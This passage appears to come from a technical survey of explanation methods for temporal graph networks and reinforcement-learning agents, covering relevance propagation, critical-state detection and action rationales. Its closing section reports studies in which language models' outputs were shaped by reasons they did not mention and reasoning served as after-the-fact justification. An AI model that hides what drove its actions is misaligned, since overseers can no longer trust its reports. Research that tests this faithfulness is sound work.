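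The Feature Explainer had the best average rank across datasets and measures (1.58), followed by the Event Explainer (2.19), TempME (2.92) and TGNNExplainer (3.31). TGNNExplainer ranked low partly because its public code considers only 20 randomly chosen events and leaves all the others in the graph, so it cannot produce a small explanation for a large graph.

### The case against explaining only the last stage

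Two papers from mid-2026 argue that TGNNExplainer and TempME miss the most important part of the model, its memory. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that these methods fix the final memories and examine only how recent events affect the steps that follow, and Xiong and colleagues make the same objection. These models have a memory so that they can use distant events, and a method that treats the memory as a fixed input cannot trace a prediction back to those events.

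The drone example shows that the objection is right about what such methods can detect, but how much they lose in practice depends on the data. When Xiong and colleagues scored only the last stage of a model that predicts simulated infections, they rarely recovered a full chain of infection. On real political events, scoring only the last stage did almost as well as their full method.

They modified TGNNExplainer so that its search also changed the node memories, but it still failed to find the infection chains. Ignoring the node memories therefore cannot be the only reason for its poor results. A search that keeps or drops whole sets of events may have trouble with long chains even when it can affect every memory.

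### Following relevance back through the messages

Both papers build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output and divides it among the numbers that produced it, one layer at a time. If a neuron's value is the sum of the inputs h_i multiplied by the weights w_i, then input i receives the share

R_i = (h_i w_i / sum of all h_j w_j) × R

of the neuron's relevance R. The shares add up to R, so relevance does not appear or disappear on the way back.

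In the drone example, LRP divides the output of 0.25 into 0.05 for the feature that the embedding step read from event 3 and 0.20 for A's memory. A's memory came from B's memory (0.3) and event 3's feature (0.1), so the 0.20 divides into 0.15 for B's memory and 0.05 for event 3's feature. B's 0.15 divides into 0.10 for C's memory and 0.05 for event 2's feature. C's 0.10 goes entirely to event 1.

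Liu and colleagues' method, MemExplainer, scores each event by the total relevance that reaches its own features and time gap. Events 1, 2 and 3 get scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to the output.

Event Relevance, the method of Xiong and colleagues, instead counts all the relevance that passes through the messages an event created, plus whatever the event's features receive in the embedding step. Event 3's message carried all 0.20 of the relevance in A's memory, and its feature received another 0.05, so its score is 0.25. Event 2's message carried 0.15 and event 1's carried 0.10. (Xiong and colleagues rescale the output to 1, which would make these scores 1, 0.6 and 0.4.)

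| Method | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage only | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shapley values, memories recomputed | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| MemExplainer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Event Relevance | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fall in output when the event is removed | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The scores differ because the methods treat relays, events that pass on information from earlier ones, differently. Event 2 added little but passed on the report from event 1. MemExplainer gives it a low score because it added little, while Event Relevance gives it a higher score because it carried that report. An investigator tracing an infection would want to see the relays, and Xiong and colleagues found that a score based only on event features recovered fewer complete infection chains than one based on messages. MemExplainer would be better for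 dividing the output among its sources without counting anything twice.

In this example, Event Relevance exactly matches the effect of removing each event, but only because the example's rules are simple. In a real GRU, removing an event also changes the gates, so the effects are no longer additive.

Xiong and colleagues extend the score to sets of events. A set's joint relevance counts only the relevance that passes through a message from every event in it. Events 1, 2 and 3 have a joint relevance of 0.10 because that much of the output travelled along the whole chain. If a fifth drone then contacted A directly, its event might score highly by itself, but its joint relevance with event 1 would be zero under the example's rules, since no path runs through both messages. A high joint score therefore shows that the events form a chain, while events with high individual scores may belong to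 unrelated chains. A graph with 468,558 events has about 17 quadrillion sets of three, so a user would need to narrow down the candidates before scoring them.

When a gate multiplies a signal, as in g ⊙ c, both methods give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the view that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself. This is questionable when a message's main effect is to close a gate, which preserves an old memory, or to open one, which erases it. The event can then be decisive and still receive almost no credit.

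### Memory backtracking in detail

MemExplainer uses two kinds of tree. A topology attribution tree divides the output among the memories and recent events that the embedding step used. For each of those memories, a memory backtracking tree traces back to the event that last changed it and divides the memory's relevance among the node's own earlier memory, the other node's memory, and the event's features and time gap. Both of these memories become new branches, and the method repeats the division for each.

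Liu and colleagues calculate one such step for a GRU with two-number memories. For the first number, the value kept from the old memory receives 53% of the relevance and the candidate receives 47%. About half of the candidate's share then goes to the other node's memory and a third to the event's feature, which ends up with about 16% of the total. Most of the rest is still attributed to earlier events.

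The tree roughly doubles in size with each level, so Liu and colleagues stop at a depth of five in most experiments. In principle, the events' contributions add up to the model's raw output before it is converted to a probability. With a depth limit, any relevance still held by memories at the last level is not assigned to any event, so the listed contributions no longer account for the whole output. Even so, on two datasets the explanations improved with depth at first and then became worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of events to choose from.

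MemExplainer looks for a set of events of a given size whose contributions together give nearly the same probability as the full graph. These are not always the events with the largest contributions. Suppose four events contribute 3, 1.5, 1 and −3, for a total of 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. For a set of two, MemExplainer would choose the events that contribute 1.5 and 1, because they also total 2.5. The two largest positive contributions total 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99.

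This makes the explanation more sufficient, but it can hide important evidence. In the example, the explanation omits the two events with the strongest effects because those effects cancel out. A user who wants to know which events pushed the model hardest in each direction would learn more from the full list of contributions.

Liu and colleagues tested sufficiency by giving the model only the selected events and measuring how far its prediction moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Lower is better. These are the averages on seven datasets when each method could keep 2% of the events:

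| Dataset | MemExplainer | Without memory route | Without selection step | TempME | TGNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.120 |
| Reddit posts | 0.164 | 0.359 | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.494 |
| UCI student messages | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.095 |
| Enron emails | 0.073 | 0.177 | 0.146 | 0.138 | 0.204 |
| Farm trade between countries | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.203 |
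| Users and music genres | 0.638 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.705 | 0.745 |
| Reddit, larger dataset | 0.682 | 0.850 | 0.979 | 1.090 | 1.732 |

MemExplainer has the lowest (best) score on every dataset. Results vary a lot from one prediction to the next, but across all datasets and explanation sizes, its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant in 77% of comparisons.

The second column of scores is the best evidence for the memory route because it comes from the same method with that route switched off. The score more than doubles for Enron emails and Reddit posts but hardly changes for farm trade, so old events evidently matter much more to some models than to others.

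Much of MemExplainer's lead over other methods comes from its selection step. Without this step, it does slightly worse than TempME on four of the seven datasets. The step also has an advantage in this test because it minimises an estimate of the divergence that the test measures. The results therefore support tracing memories, but they do not show that MemExplainer's individual contribution scores are more accurate than TempME's.

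### What an explanation costs on a large graph

The political-events data contain 468,558 events over ten months. Xiong and colleagues timed several methods on this graph and on small artificial social networks of about 50 events, using a laptop processor:

| Method | Political events | Small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Event Relevance | 20 minutes | 3.5 seconds |
| Gradient × input | 5 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
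| Masking events one by one | about 325 days | 1 second |
| TGNNExplainer, search only | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |

Gradient × input multiplies each event's features by the rate at which the output changes with them. Like Event Relevance, it scores every event in one backward pass, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes and can fluctuate sharply in deep networks. Masking requires a new run of the model for each event, and one run on the large graph takes about a minute. TGNNExplainer is fast because it is limited to 25 events, about 0.005% of the total. Its time also excludes training the navigator.

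MemExplainer took at most six seconds per explanation on its own datasets, even at a depth of ten, because the depth limit keeps it from tracing the whole history. On Wikipedia data, Sussek and Heindorf's Event Explainer took about 1.8 seconds per explanation, and the Feature Explainer took about 50 seconds for each event it examined.

Given these times, it may make sense to combine methods. Event Relevance could rank all 468,558 political events in 20 minutes, and masking the top 20 one at a time would take about 20 minutes more. Masking these events would check the ranking against the model's behaviour, but it would not reveal an important event that the ranking had missed.

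## Finding the time steps that decided an episode

A power-grid controller can take thousands of actions in one episode, and most may have no effect on how long the grid survives. An analyst who wants to know why an episode ended early needs a short list of steps to examine. Researchers developed most methods for making such a list on single agents in video games, but the methods also suit policies that act on graphs because they usually need only states, actions and returns.

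### Reading the policy's own scores

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state s by the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

If Q is 0.8 for going left at the fork and 0.3 for going right, the fork scores 0.5. In open sky, where either direction leads to the target, the score is close to 0.

HIGHLIGHTS uses these scores to make a short video of how an agent behaves. It runs the agent in simulation, scores every state, and keeps a list of the highest-scoring states along with the states around them. For a Pac-Man agent, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each. The top states may all look alike, so a second version compares each new state's score with that of the most similar state on the list instead of the lowest-scoring one. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for a user study.

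The gap between the highest and lowest Q can mislead when there are many actions. Suppose nine actions have a Q of 0.8 and one has a Q of 0. The gap is 0.8, although almost any choice would do and a competent agent would never consider the bad one. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative called LazyMDP, which subtracts the average Q instead of the lowest and would give this state a score of 0.08. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) raises a similar objection and adjusts the gap by how close the agent is to its goal, as measured by V.

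Amir and Amir point out another weakness. The Q-values are the agent's own estimates, so a poorly trained agent may give all its actions similar values in a situation that people would recognise as dangerous.

When a policy outputs only action probabilities, the gap between the highest and lowest log probability can replace the Q gap. A drone that goes left with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01 has a gap of 4.6. This gap measures how strongly the policy prefers one action, which may not match how much the choice affects the mission.

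### Predicting the return from the whole episode

Another approach ignores the policy's scores and looks for patterns in recorded episodes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, fit a model that predicts the return of an episode from its states and actions. A recurrent network first turns each step into a vector h_t, and a small network turns the last of these into a vector e for the whole episode. A Gaussian process then gives every step a value. This is a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to get similar values, with a function called a kernel defining similarity. EDGE adds two kernels:

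k = α_t² · k_step(h, h′) + α_e² · k_episode(e, e′)

The first compares individual steps, and the second compares the episodes they belong to. EDGE can therefore use the fact that episodes from one agent often fall into groups, such as flights that all took the left route. Finally, a linear formula predicts the return from the step values f_t:

return = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_T f_T + noise

The weight w_t is the importance of step t. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, which is a problem if step 40 is a decision point in one flight but not in another. Guo and colleagues suggest either adding the steps in an episode that correlate strongly with the globally important ones, or having a small network set the weights separately for each episode.

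Yu and colleagues built AIRS to score individual episodes from the start. A recurrent network turns the states into vectors x_t, each of which also carries information about earlier states. Two further networks, θ and g, produce one number each per step, and the predicted return is

r = Σ_t θ(x_t) · g(x_t) + b

The importance of step t is the absolute value of θ(x_t). A stability penalty pushes the model to behave like a linear formula with coefficients θ near each episode, so that similar episodes get similar explanations. A filter then removes steps whose states correlate only weakly with the return, on the view that a state common to all episodes cannot explain why their returns differ.

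Like an attention weight, an AIRS score can be high for a step that adds nothing to the prediction. If θ is 2 and g is 0, for example, the step still gets a score of 2. Training also doesn't fully determine the size of θ. Doubling θ and halving g at one step would double that step's score without changing the predictions or the stability penalty. In practice, Yu and colleagues found that AIRS scores varied less between training runs than those of gradient-based methods.

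### A ten-step flight

The value gap and the reward model can disagree even when both are accurate. Suppose drone A reaches the fork at step 4, where Q is 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right, and A always goes left. By step 7, a gust has blown A so far off course in one flight in five that the mission can no longer succeed. All the other flights succeed. A's choice of action affects the outcome only at the fork.

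A reward model needs only one fact to predict the return of these flights. It can set b to 1, g(x_7) to 1 if A is off course and 0 otherwise, and θ(x_7) to −1. For a flight that the gust ruined, the scores are:

| Step | What happens | Value gap | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Open sky | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A goes left at the fork | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5–6 | Left route | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | A is off course | 0 | 1 |
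| 8–10 | A stays off course | 0 | 0 |

The value gap picks step 4 because it compares A's action with one that A never takes. The reward model compares only flights that happened, and A went left at the fork in all of them. The fork therefore cannot explain why some flights succeeded and others failed, and the AIRS filter would remove it. Step 7 is the better answer if an operator asks why this flight failed when others succeeded, and step 4 is better if the operator asks which of A's decisions had the most at stake, even though going left was the right decision.

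How the reward model assigns credit also depends on which flights it learned from. If A had gone right in half of them, the route would help predict the return. AIRS receives states but not actions, so the credit would probably go to step 5, where the state first shows which way A turned.

Even with the same flights, a model could put all its weight on step 10 instead of step 7 and predict equally well, because A stays off course until the end. An accurate reward model can therefore highlight a moment when the outcome was already settled.

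### What the weights can say about the policy

EDGE approximates the relationship between episodes and returns, so Guo and colleagues claim too much when they describe it as approximating the agent's decision-making process. Two policies can take the same actions while using different information, like the two vehicles at the junction. If the policies' records are identical, EDGE and AIRS would learn the same weights for both, so the weights cannot show which information either policy used.

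EDGE needs no access to the policy network, which Guo and colleagues count as an advantage because the method can then explain a policy of any design. But this also limits its explanations. A high weight shows only that a step helps predict the return when this policy acts in this environment. Testing whether A's action at that step changed the return requires changing the action, as Yu and colleagues do when they test AIRS by replacing actions with random ones. In the ten-step flight, step 7 would fail that test because no action there makes any difference.

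The value gap is closer to the policy's computation in some systems than in others. An agent trained by deep Q-learning takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the gap comes from the values it uses to choose. In agents with a separate policy network, the value function helps in training but, as Yu and colleagues note, does not guide actions.

### Learning which steps can be randomised

StateMask changes the agent's actions and observes what happens to the return. Cheng and colleagues train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and decides whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. The agent itself stays fixed. The mask's task is to randomise as many actions as possible while minimising

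|return with the mask − original return|

where both returns are averages over many episodes. The more readily the mask randomises a state, the less important the state is. In the video game Pong, the agent can move its paddle at random while the ball is travelling away, but not when the ball is about to arrive. In the ten-step flight, the mask should randomise every step except the fork.

The mask could achieve a perfect score by never randomising anything, so Cheng and colleagues require a minimum share of random actions. They also limit each training update, because simply raising the masked return when it is too low and lowering it when it is too high can overshoot repeatedly. If the original return is 20 and the masked agent gets 17, the next update must aim for a return between 17 and 23, so the error cannot grow beyond 3.

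Across ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. The masks therefore had little effect on return, but this is easy to achieve by randomising only a few steps.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can miss steps that offset each other. If randomising step 2 lowers the return by 0.3 and randomising step 6 raises it by 0.3, randomising both leaves the return unchanged, so the mask may treat both steps as unimportant. If A has two chances to correct its course and needs only one, the mask can randomise either chance but not both, and which one it marks as important may be arbitrary. The same problem arose with the messages from B and D, when either was enough to make A turn left.

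Like value functions, StateMask works with average returns, so it may miss the time step that decided a particular episode. *RICE* (2024) improves StateMask and restarts an agent's training from the critical states this improved version finds.

StateMask explains each agent in a team separately, so it could miss a moment when two drones can cover for each other and the team can tolerate one of them failing but not both. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives each agent its own mask and has the agents share the states they have masked, in order to find such jointly critical states. The agents keep learning while the masks are being trained, so the result describes a changing policy.

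The details of MAGIC-MASK need checking before anyone reuses it. Its main loss, as printed, only pushes the average mask value towards 0.5, so a mask that outputs 0.5 everywhere would satisfy it. Any information about importance must come from the additional reward-preservation terms, which appear in the algorithm without a definition. The algorithm also labels the shared states "critical", but these are the states where it randomises actions, so they should be the least critical.

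### Finding critical frames in a video

Sometimes only a video of the agent is available, with no record of its actions. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, introduced the Deep State Identifier for this case. One network, the return predictor, estimates the return from the frames. A second, the detector, gives each frame a mask value between 0 and 1. Three losses train the detector:

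- Importance preservation: the return predictor should still be accurate when it receives only the selected frames.
- Compactness: the mask values should add up to as little as possible.
- Reverse loss: the return predictor should be inaccurate when it receives only the frames that the detector left out.

The first loss trains the detector to select a sufficient set of frames, and the third trains it to select a necessary one. Without the third, the detector may drop critical frames to keep the set small.

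A video with missing frames has no true return, because no agent could have produced it. Liu and colleagues therefore must assume that a predictor trained on complete videos also works on incomplete ones. Their method has the same limitation as EDGE and AIRS, since it hides frames from a predictor and leaves the agent's actions unchanged. It can pick out a late frame that shows all the drones at the target because that frame is strong evidence of success, even though the outcome was decided earlier.

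### Measuring the loss directly

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the quantity that many of these scores try to estimate. The true criticality of step t is the expected loss of return if n random actions replace the policy's actions from that step on:

c(t, n) = E[return | policy] − E[return | n random actions from t, then policy]

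At the fork, the policy's expected return is 0.8. A random choice between left and right gives (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, so c(4, 1) is 0.25. At step 7, c is 0.

To estimate c, Grushin and colleagues save the simulator's state at step t and run the episode forward many times with different random actions, until the sampling error is small enough. They also cut each run short, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. If γ is 0.99, stopping after 459 steps leaves an expected error of about 1%. The procedure is still too slow to use while an agent is operating, and it needs a simulator that can repeat the same situation.

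Operators can use criticality in the form of a safety margin, which is the largest number of random actions, starting at the current step, that would keep the expected loss within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, drone A has a margin of 3 at step 1, because three random actions in open sky do no harm but a fourth would be taken at the fork. The margin is 2 at step 2, 1 at step 3 and 0 at the fork.

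For live use, Grushin and colleagues estimate the margin from a fast proxy, either the Q gap or the log-probability gap. They measured the proxy and the true criticality in 1,000 episodes, then calculated an upper bound on 95% of the true criticalities for each proxy value and each n. On new data from two Atari games, the bounds held between 93% and 100% of the time, although the proxy itself was often inaccurate. In Pong, one agent's proxy underestimated the importance of some situations even though the agent played almost perfectly. A poor proxy makes the margins too cautious, so safe situations look dangerous.

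In the shooting game Beamrider, at a tolerance of 1, one agent's margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole episodes but 2.5 actions one step before the agent was destroyed. Just before destruction, the proxy was in its top 5% in 47% of cases for this agent, but in only 22% for a second agent trained by a different method. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised only 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the first agent's losses. They did not test this, and a warning one step before destruction may come too late.

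They also acknowledge that the definition can give a low score to a step where the policy chooses badly. If A's policy wrongly went right at the fork, its expected return would be 0.3, and a random choice would raise it to 0.55. The criticality would be −0.25, even though this is the step where a better decision would help the mission most. The Q gap would still be 0.5 if the Q-values were accurate.

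### Random actions, likely actions and better actions

Recent work on language-model agents instead defines a state's criticality by how much the final reward varies with the action chosen there. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each state, they sampled new actions from the agent's own policy, let the agent finish the task after each one, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. In more than half of 294 states, the new actions made almost no difference to the reward. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4.

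Sampling is expensive, so CARL uses the entropy of the agent's actions as a proxy, which treats uncertainty as a sign that a state is critical. The log-probability gap does the opposite and treats a strong preference as the sign. Both can make sense, because they answer different questions. Suppose that the final reward at the fork is exactly 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right:

| Probability of going left | Loss from a random action | Standard deviation when resampling |
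|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.245 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

An outside disturbance can do a lot of harm when a policy is confident, but the policy's own choices hardly vary. An undecided policy is already choosing at random, so substituting a random action does no further harm, even though the policy's own choices change the result a lot. Entropy is only a rough guide to criticality. The effect size that Shen and colleagues report implies that a high-criticality state would have higher entropy than a low-criticality one in about 71% of random pairs.

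Another definition, used in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), calls a state critical if adjusting the policy there would bring a large gain. By this definition, the fork is not critical for a drone that always goes left, since its policy there cannot improve. In the paper's test, an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and some of the ordinary steps towards the key counted as critical because the original policy was bad at them. *Critical-State RL* (2026) also defines critical states relative to a particular policy, and requires that a label for the agent's behaviour there be available within a few turns. The search for a decisive error in a team of language-model agents is also based on room for improvement.

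### Linking another agent's earlier action to a later decision

A list of critical steps does not show how one drone's action at step 2 affected another's at step 4. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, trace such links with a layered influence graph. Each layer is a time step, and each node in it is an agent or other object. To measure the influence of object i on a decision, they hide i from the observation and compare the action probabilities before and after:

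influence = D_JS[π(· | full history) ‖ π(· | history with i hidden)]

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. If the influence exceeds a threshold, an edge connects the two nodes in neighbouring layers, with the influence as its weight.

Wu and colleagues measure an early action's influence on a later decision by computing the maximum flow between the two nodes, which is the most that could pass from one to the other if each edge's weight were its capacity. Suppose D at step 2 influences B by 0.5 and C by 0.2 at step 3, and B and C influence A at step 4 by 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. The route through B can carry 0.3 and the route through C can carry 0.2, so D's influence on A is 0.5.

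The graph also saves computation. Testing every decision in an episode of T steps by hiding each of k objects at every earlier step takes O(kT²) tests. The graph requires tests only between neighbouring layers, and Wu and colleagues put their number at O(kT). With five objects and 100 steps, that is about 500 tests instead of 25,000. Scoring every pair of objects separately would take k times as many tests as the graph does now, but the number would still grow linearly with the length of the episode.

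The saving makes the result less exact, because the maximum flow is only an upper limit on the influence that passes from one object to another. D might have made B slow down, while A reacted only to B's report of an obstacle. Both edges would have high weights and the flow would be large, even though D did not affect A. An operator with a simulator could check by changing D's action at step 2 and seeing whether A still turns left.

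## Giving reasons for an action in words, paths or rules

An operator who learns that B's message mattered at the fork still has to work out how it led A to turn left. An action rationale states the connection, as in "A went left because B reported an obstacle on the right". The rationale is more useful than a highlighted edge, but it can be wrong in more ways. How far it can be trusted depends a lot on whether it helped to produce the action or came afterwards.

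### From a graph of facts to a sentence

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventure games and explains its moves. The game describes a scene in words, and the agent replies with commands such as "take egg".

HEX-RL stores the facts it has learned as edges in a knowledge graph, such as ⟨player, has, bottle⟩. After each move, a question-answering model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "What am I carrying?", and the agent updates the graph with the answers. The agent sorts the facts into four subgraphs: attributes of objects, the player's possessions, objects in the room, and other information such as locations.

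The network first combines the game's text and the whole graph into a vector q. It then compares q with the vectors g′_i of the four subgraphs to compute attention weights α_i. The policy acts on

v = q + Σ_i α_i ⊙ g′_i

To explain a move, HEX-RL adds up the attention weights for each entity in a subgraph, takes the entities with the highest totals, and inserts their facts into templates. For example, ⟨player, has, object⟩ becomes "I have object". When the agent opened a bottle in a kitchen, the explanation was "I am in the Kitchen now. I have bottle. Bottle is interactable."

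The templates guarantee that the sentences match the graph, but the graph can be wrong. In the kitchen scene, the game's text puts the bottle on a table, so "I have bottle" seems to be false. It could still be a faithful explanation if the policy acted on that mistaken fact.

The sentences are less certain to match the policy's reasons. Attention weights can be high for inputs that add nothing, as with D's empty message to drone A. In the formula, the vector q also goes straight into v, so the game's text or the whole graph can influence the policy without this appearing in the weights α_i.

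The graph limits which actions are possible because HEX-RL can name only objects in it, so the agent could not have opened the bottle if the graph had not contained one. But the same is true of taking or throwing the bottle, so the explanation does not show why the agent opened it. For "take egg", the whole explanation was "egg is interactable", which would justify almost any action involving an egg.

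### Relating a move to the rest of the game

Some moves make sense only later. A player may pick up a lamp for no reward and need it much later to cross a dark room. HEX-RL therefore has a second stage that analyses 300 recorded games. For a step A and a later step B, it estimates

P(A | B) = games containing both A and B / games containing B

HEX-RL works backwards from the goal and keeps links between actions that have a probability above 0.5. For example, if the player took the egg in every game in which they opened it, the probability is 1, and HEX-RL gives opening the egg as the reason for taking it.

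Two more filters shorten the list. A language model trained on records of people playing text games generates actions that might follow step A, and HEX-RL keeps step B only if its action is among them. The last filter keeps steps that share an object or a location, earn a reward, or have a value estimate far from zero.

The first filter can treat a habitual step as a required one. If drone A went left in all its recorded flights, the probability of a left turn given a successful arrival would be 1, although A could also have arrived by going right. The second filter favours steps that a human player would take. Peng and colleagues expected this to produce more natural explanations, which is a reason to expect them to be more plausible but not more faithful.

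The method also has trouble when many routes lead to the same place. In the game Zork, HEX-RL failed to identify the essential steps before opening a window because the player could reach the north side of the house in too many ways.

### How people rated HEX-RL

Peng and colleagues recruited 40 people online, most of them unfamiliar with the games, to compare HEX-RL's explanations of single moves with simpler ones that quoted the part of the game's text that had received the most attention. Each participant read 10 pairs from a pool of 60, covering three games, and at least five people judged each pair. Participants chose the explanation that made them more confident in the agent's choice, seemed more human-like, and better helped them understand the choice.

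Most participants preferred HEX-RL on all three questions, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). Its lead was smallest for human-likeness. Participants who preferred the quotations called them intuitive but often incoherent, and found HEX-RL's sentences robotic.

Answers to the three questions were closely related, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.89, so participants may partly have been reporting one overall impression three times. None of the questions measured faithfulness. A participant can judge whether "I have key" is a sensible reason for using a key, but cannot tell whether that fact affected the policy. Deleting the fact from the graph and rerunning the policy would test this more directly.

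In another study, participants read a whole game and rated explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations from the second stage scored about the same as the move-by-move ones for confidence, human-likeness, understanding and readability, but significantly higher for helping readers understand the sequence of actions in light of the goal. Peng and colleagues also tested the filters with 30 participants. Adding the language model improved confidence and understanding, while adding the last filter improved all three original measures.

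The explanations came with little loss in performance. Across nine games, HEX-RL averaged 28.2% of the available points at the end of training, compared with 30.8% for the best earlier agent in the comparison. Its highest scores during the same period were slightly better, at 35.8% versus 34.9%.

### Paths that lead to a recommendation

A recommender can make the explanation part of the decision. In *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to walk through a knowledge graph of users, products and their relationships. The walk starts at the user and follows one edge at a time. The system recommends the product where the walk ends and gives the path as the explanation.

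Suppose the policy reaches a camping stove in three steps, going from the user to a tent they bought, from the tent to its brand, and from the brand to the stove it makes. If the steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the path has a probability of 0.10, their product. The policy could also reach the stove through another customer who bought the same lamp as the user, with a probability of 0.06.

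*Empowering recommender systems using automatically generated Knowledge Graphs and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system that collects several such paths and shows the most probable one. Here, it would show the path through the brand. That path is real, but it accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.16 probability of reaching the stove. It also does not explain why the neural network, which chooses each step, followed the brand edge from the tent instead of another edge.

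Paths reflect the system's reasons less closely when designers choose them for their appeal to users. *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* (2022) adds recency, popularity and diversity as goals, partly by adjusting the policy's results afterwards. If the system recommends the stove partly because its path includes a recent purchase, recency is one of the reasons, but the path does not show this. If the system swaps in a more appealing path after choosing the stove, the new path shows only that a connection exists.

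### Rules that choose the action

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, split each decision between a network and a set of rules. Their agent plays cooking games and receives a knowledge graph of the kitchen and the recipe. A GNN first chooses a group of actions, such as "cut" or "cook", and rules then choose the action within that group.

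The rules come from 300,000 recorded decisions by an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, the teacher. Mu and colleagues replace specific names with general ones, so that ⟨potato, in, player⟩ becomes ⟨object, in, player⟩. They then score each edge e for action group k:

importance = freq_k(e) · log(1 / freq(e))

Here freq_k(e) is the fraction of states with an action from group k that contain the edge, and freq(e) is the fraction of all states that contain it. An edge present in every "cut" state and a fifth of all states would score log 5, or 1.61. An edge present in every state would score 0, because it cannot distinguish cutting from other actions.

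The method found four edges for "cut": the player has the object, the recipe needs it cut in a particular way, it is part of the recipe, and it is still uncut. The agent chooses the action with the most matching edges. If the player has an uncut potato that the recipe needs sliced, "slice potato" scores 4 and "dice potato" scores 3.

This fully explains why the agent sliced the potato instead of dicing it, because the count determined that choice. The explanation would be faithful even if one of the edges had entered the rule by coincidence. The rule cannot explain why the agent chose to cut instead of cook, since that choice came from the GNN. If the recipe also needed a sliced carrot and the player had a carrot, both vegetables would score 4 and the rule would give no reason to slice one before the other.

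The rules also do not explain the teacher's behavior. On the hardest training games, the hybrid agent scored 65.5% and the teacher 100%, so the two behaved differently. The rules helped with new games, though. On the first two of four difficulty levels, the hybrid agent scored 100% in unseen games, while the teacher scored 83.8% and 68%. When Mu and colleagues replaced the rules with a network at the first level, the score in unseen games fell from 100% to 70%.

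### Sentences written after the fact

Developers can also give a salient subgraph or a log to a separate language model and ask it to explain the action. This works with any policy, but the subgraph has to match what the policy used, and the explanation has to match the subgraph.

In the version of the drone example where B and D both report the obstacle, a mask with a high size penalty keeps only B's message. A language model could turn this into "A went left to avoid the obstacle that B reported". The sentence describes the mask accurately but leaves out D, whose message alone would also have sent A left, and adds a purpose, "to avoid", that is not in the mask. A reader could catch an invented message by checking the sentence against the log, but that would not show whether the policy used the messages it mentions.

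Asking a model to explain its own output may not solve the problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers insert a reason into a model's written reasoning and check whether the model later mentions it. One inserted reason for leaving Einstein out of an answer was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. As the title indicates, such reasons affected the answers, but the models did not mention them. A separate model used to explain the output has even less information, since it sees only what the developer gives it.

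### Reasoning written before the action

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The model reads this text when producing the action, so the action can depend on it. Researchers can change the text to test whether the action does depend on it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports such a test with agents that had to track which files were locked. When a file's status had changed since the start of the log, one model usually relied on the old status if it acted without reasoning. It moved the locked file in 17 pairs of logs and the unlocked one in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. Replacing its reasoning with the reasoning from the other log in a pair also changed the action, so the text affected what the agent did.

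Reasoning may affect an answer less when the model has already learned that answer. In one case in *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change, yet its final answer was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the reasoning was a justification after the fact. One case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that reasoning can come before an answer without determining it.

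The text can also contradict itself. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and state their estimated chance of winning, the rule they were following, their decision and their action. The stated decision differed from the action only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which clearly stated a decision in only 62% of responses. A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", put the mismatch at 26.4% for Haiku, but it often picked up options the model had considered and rejected.

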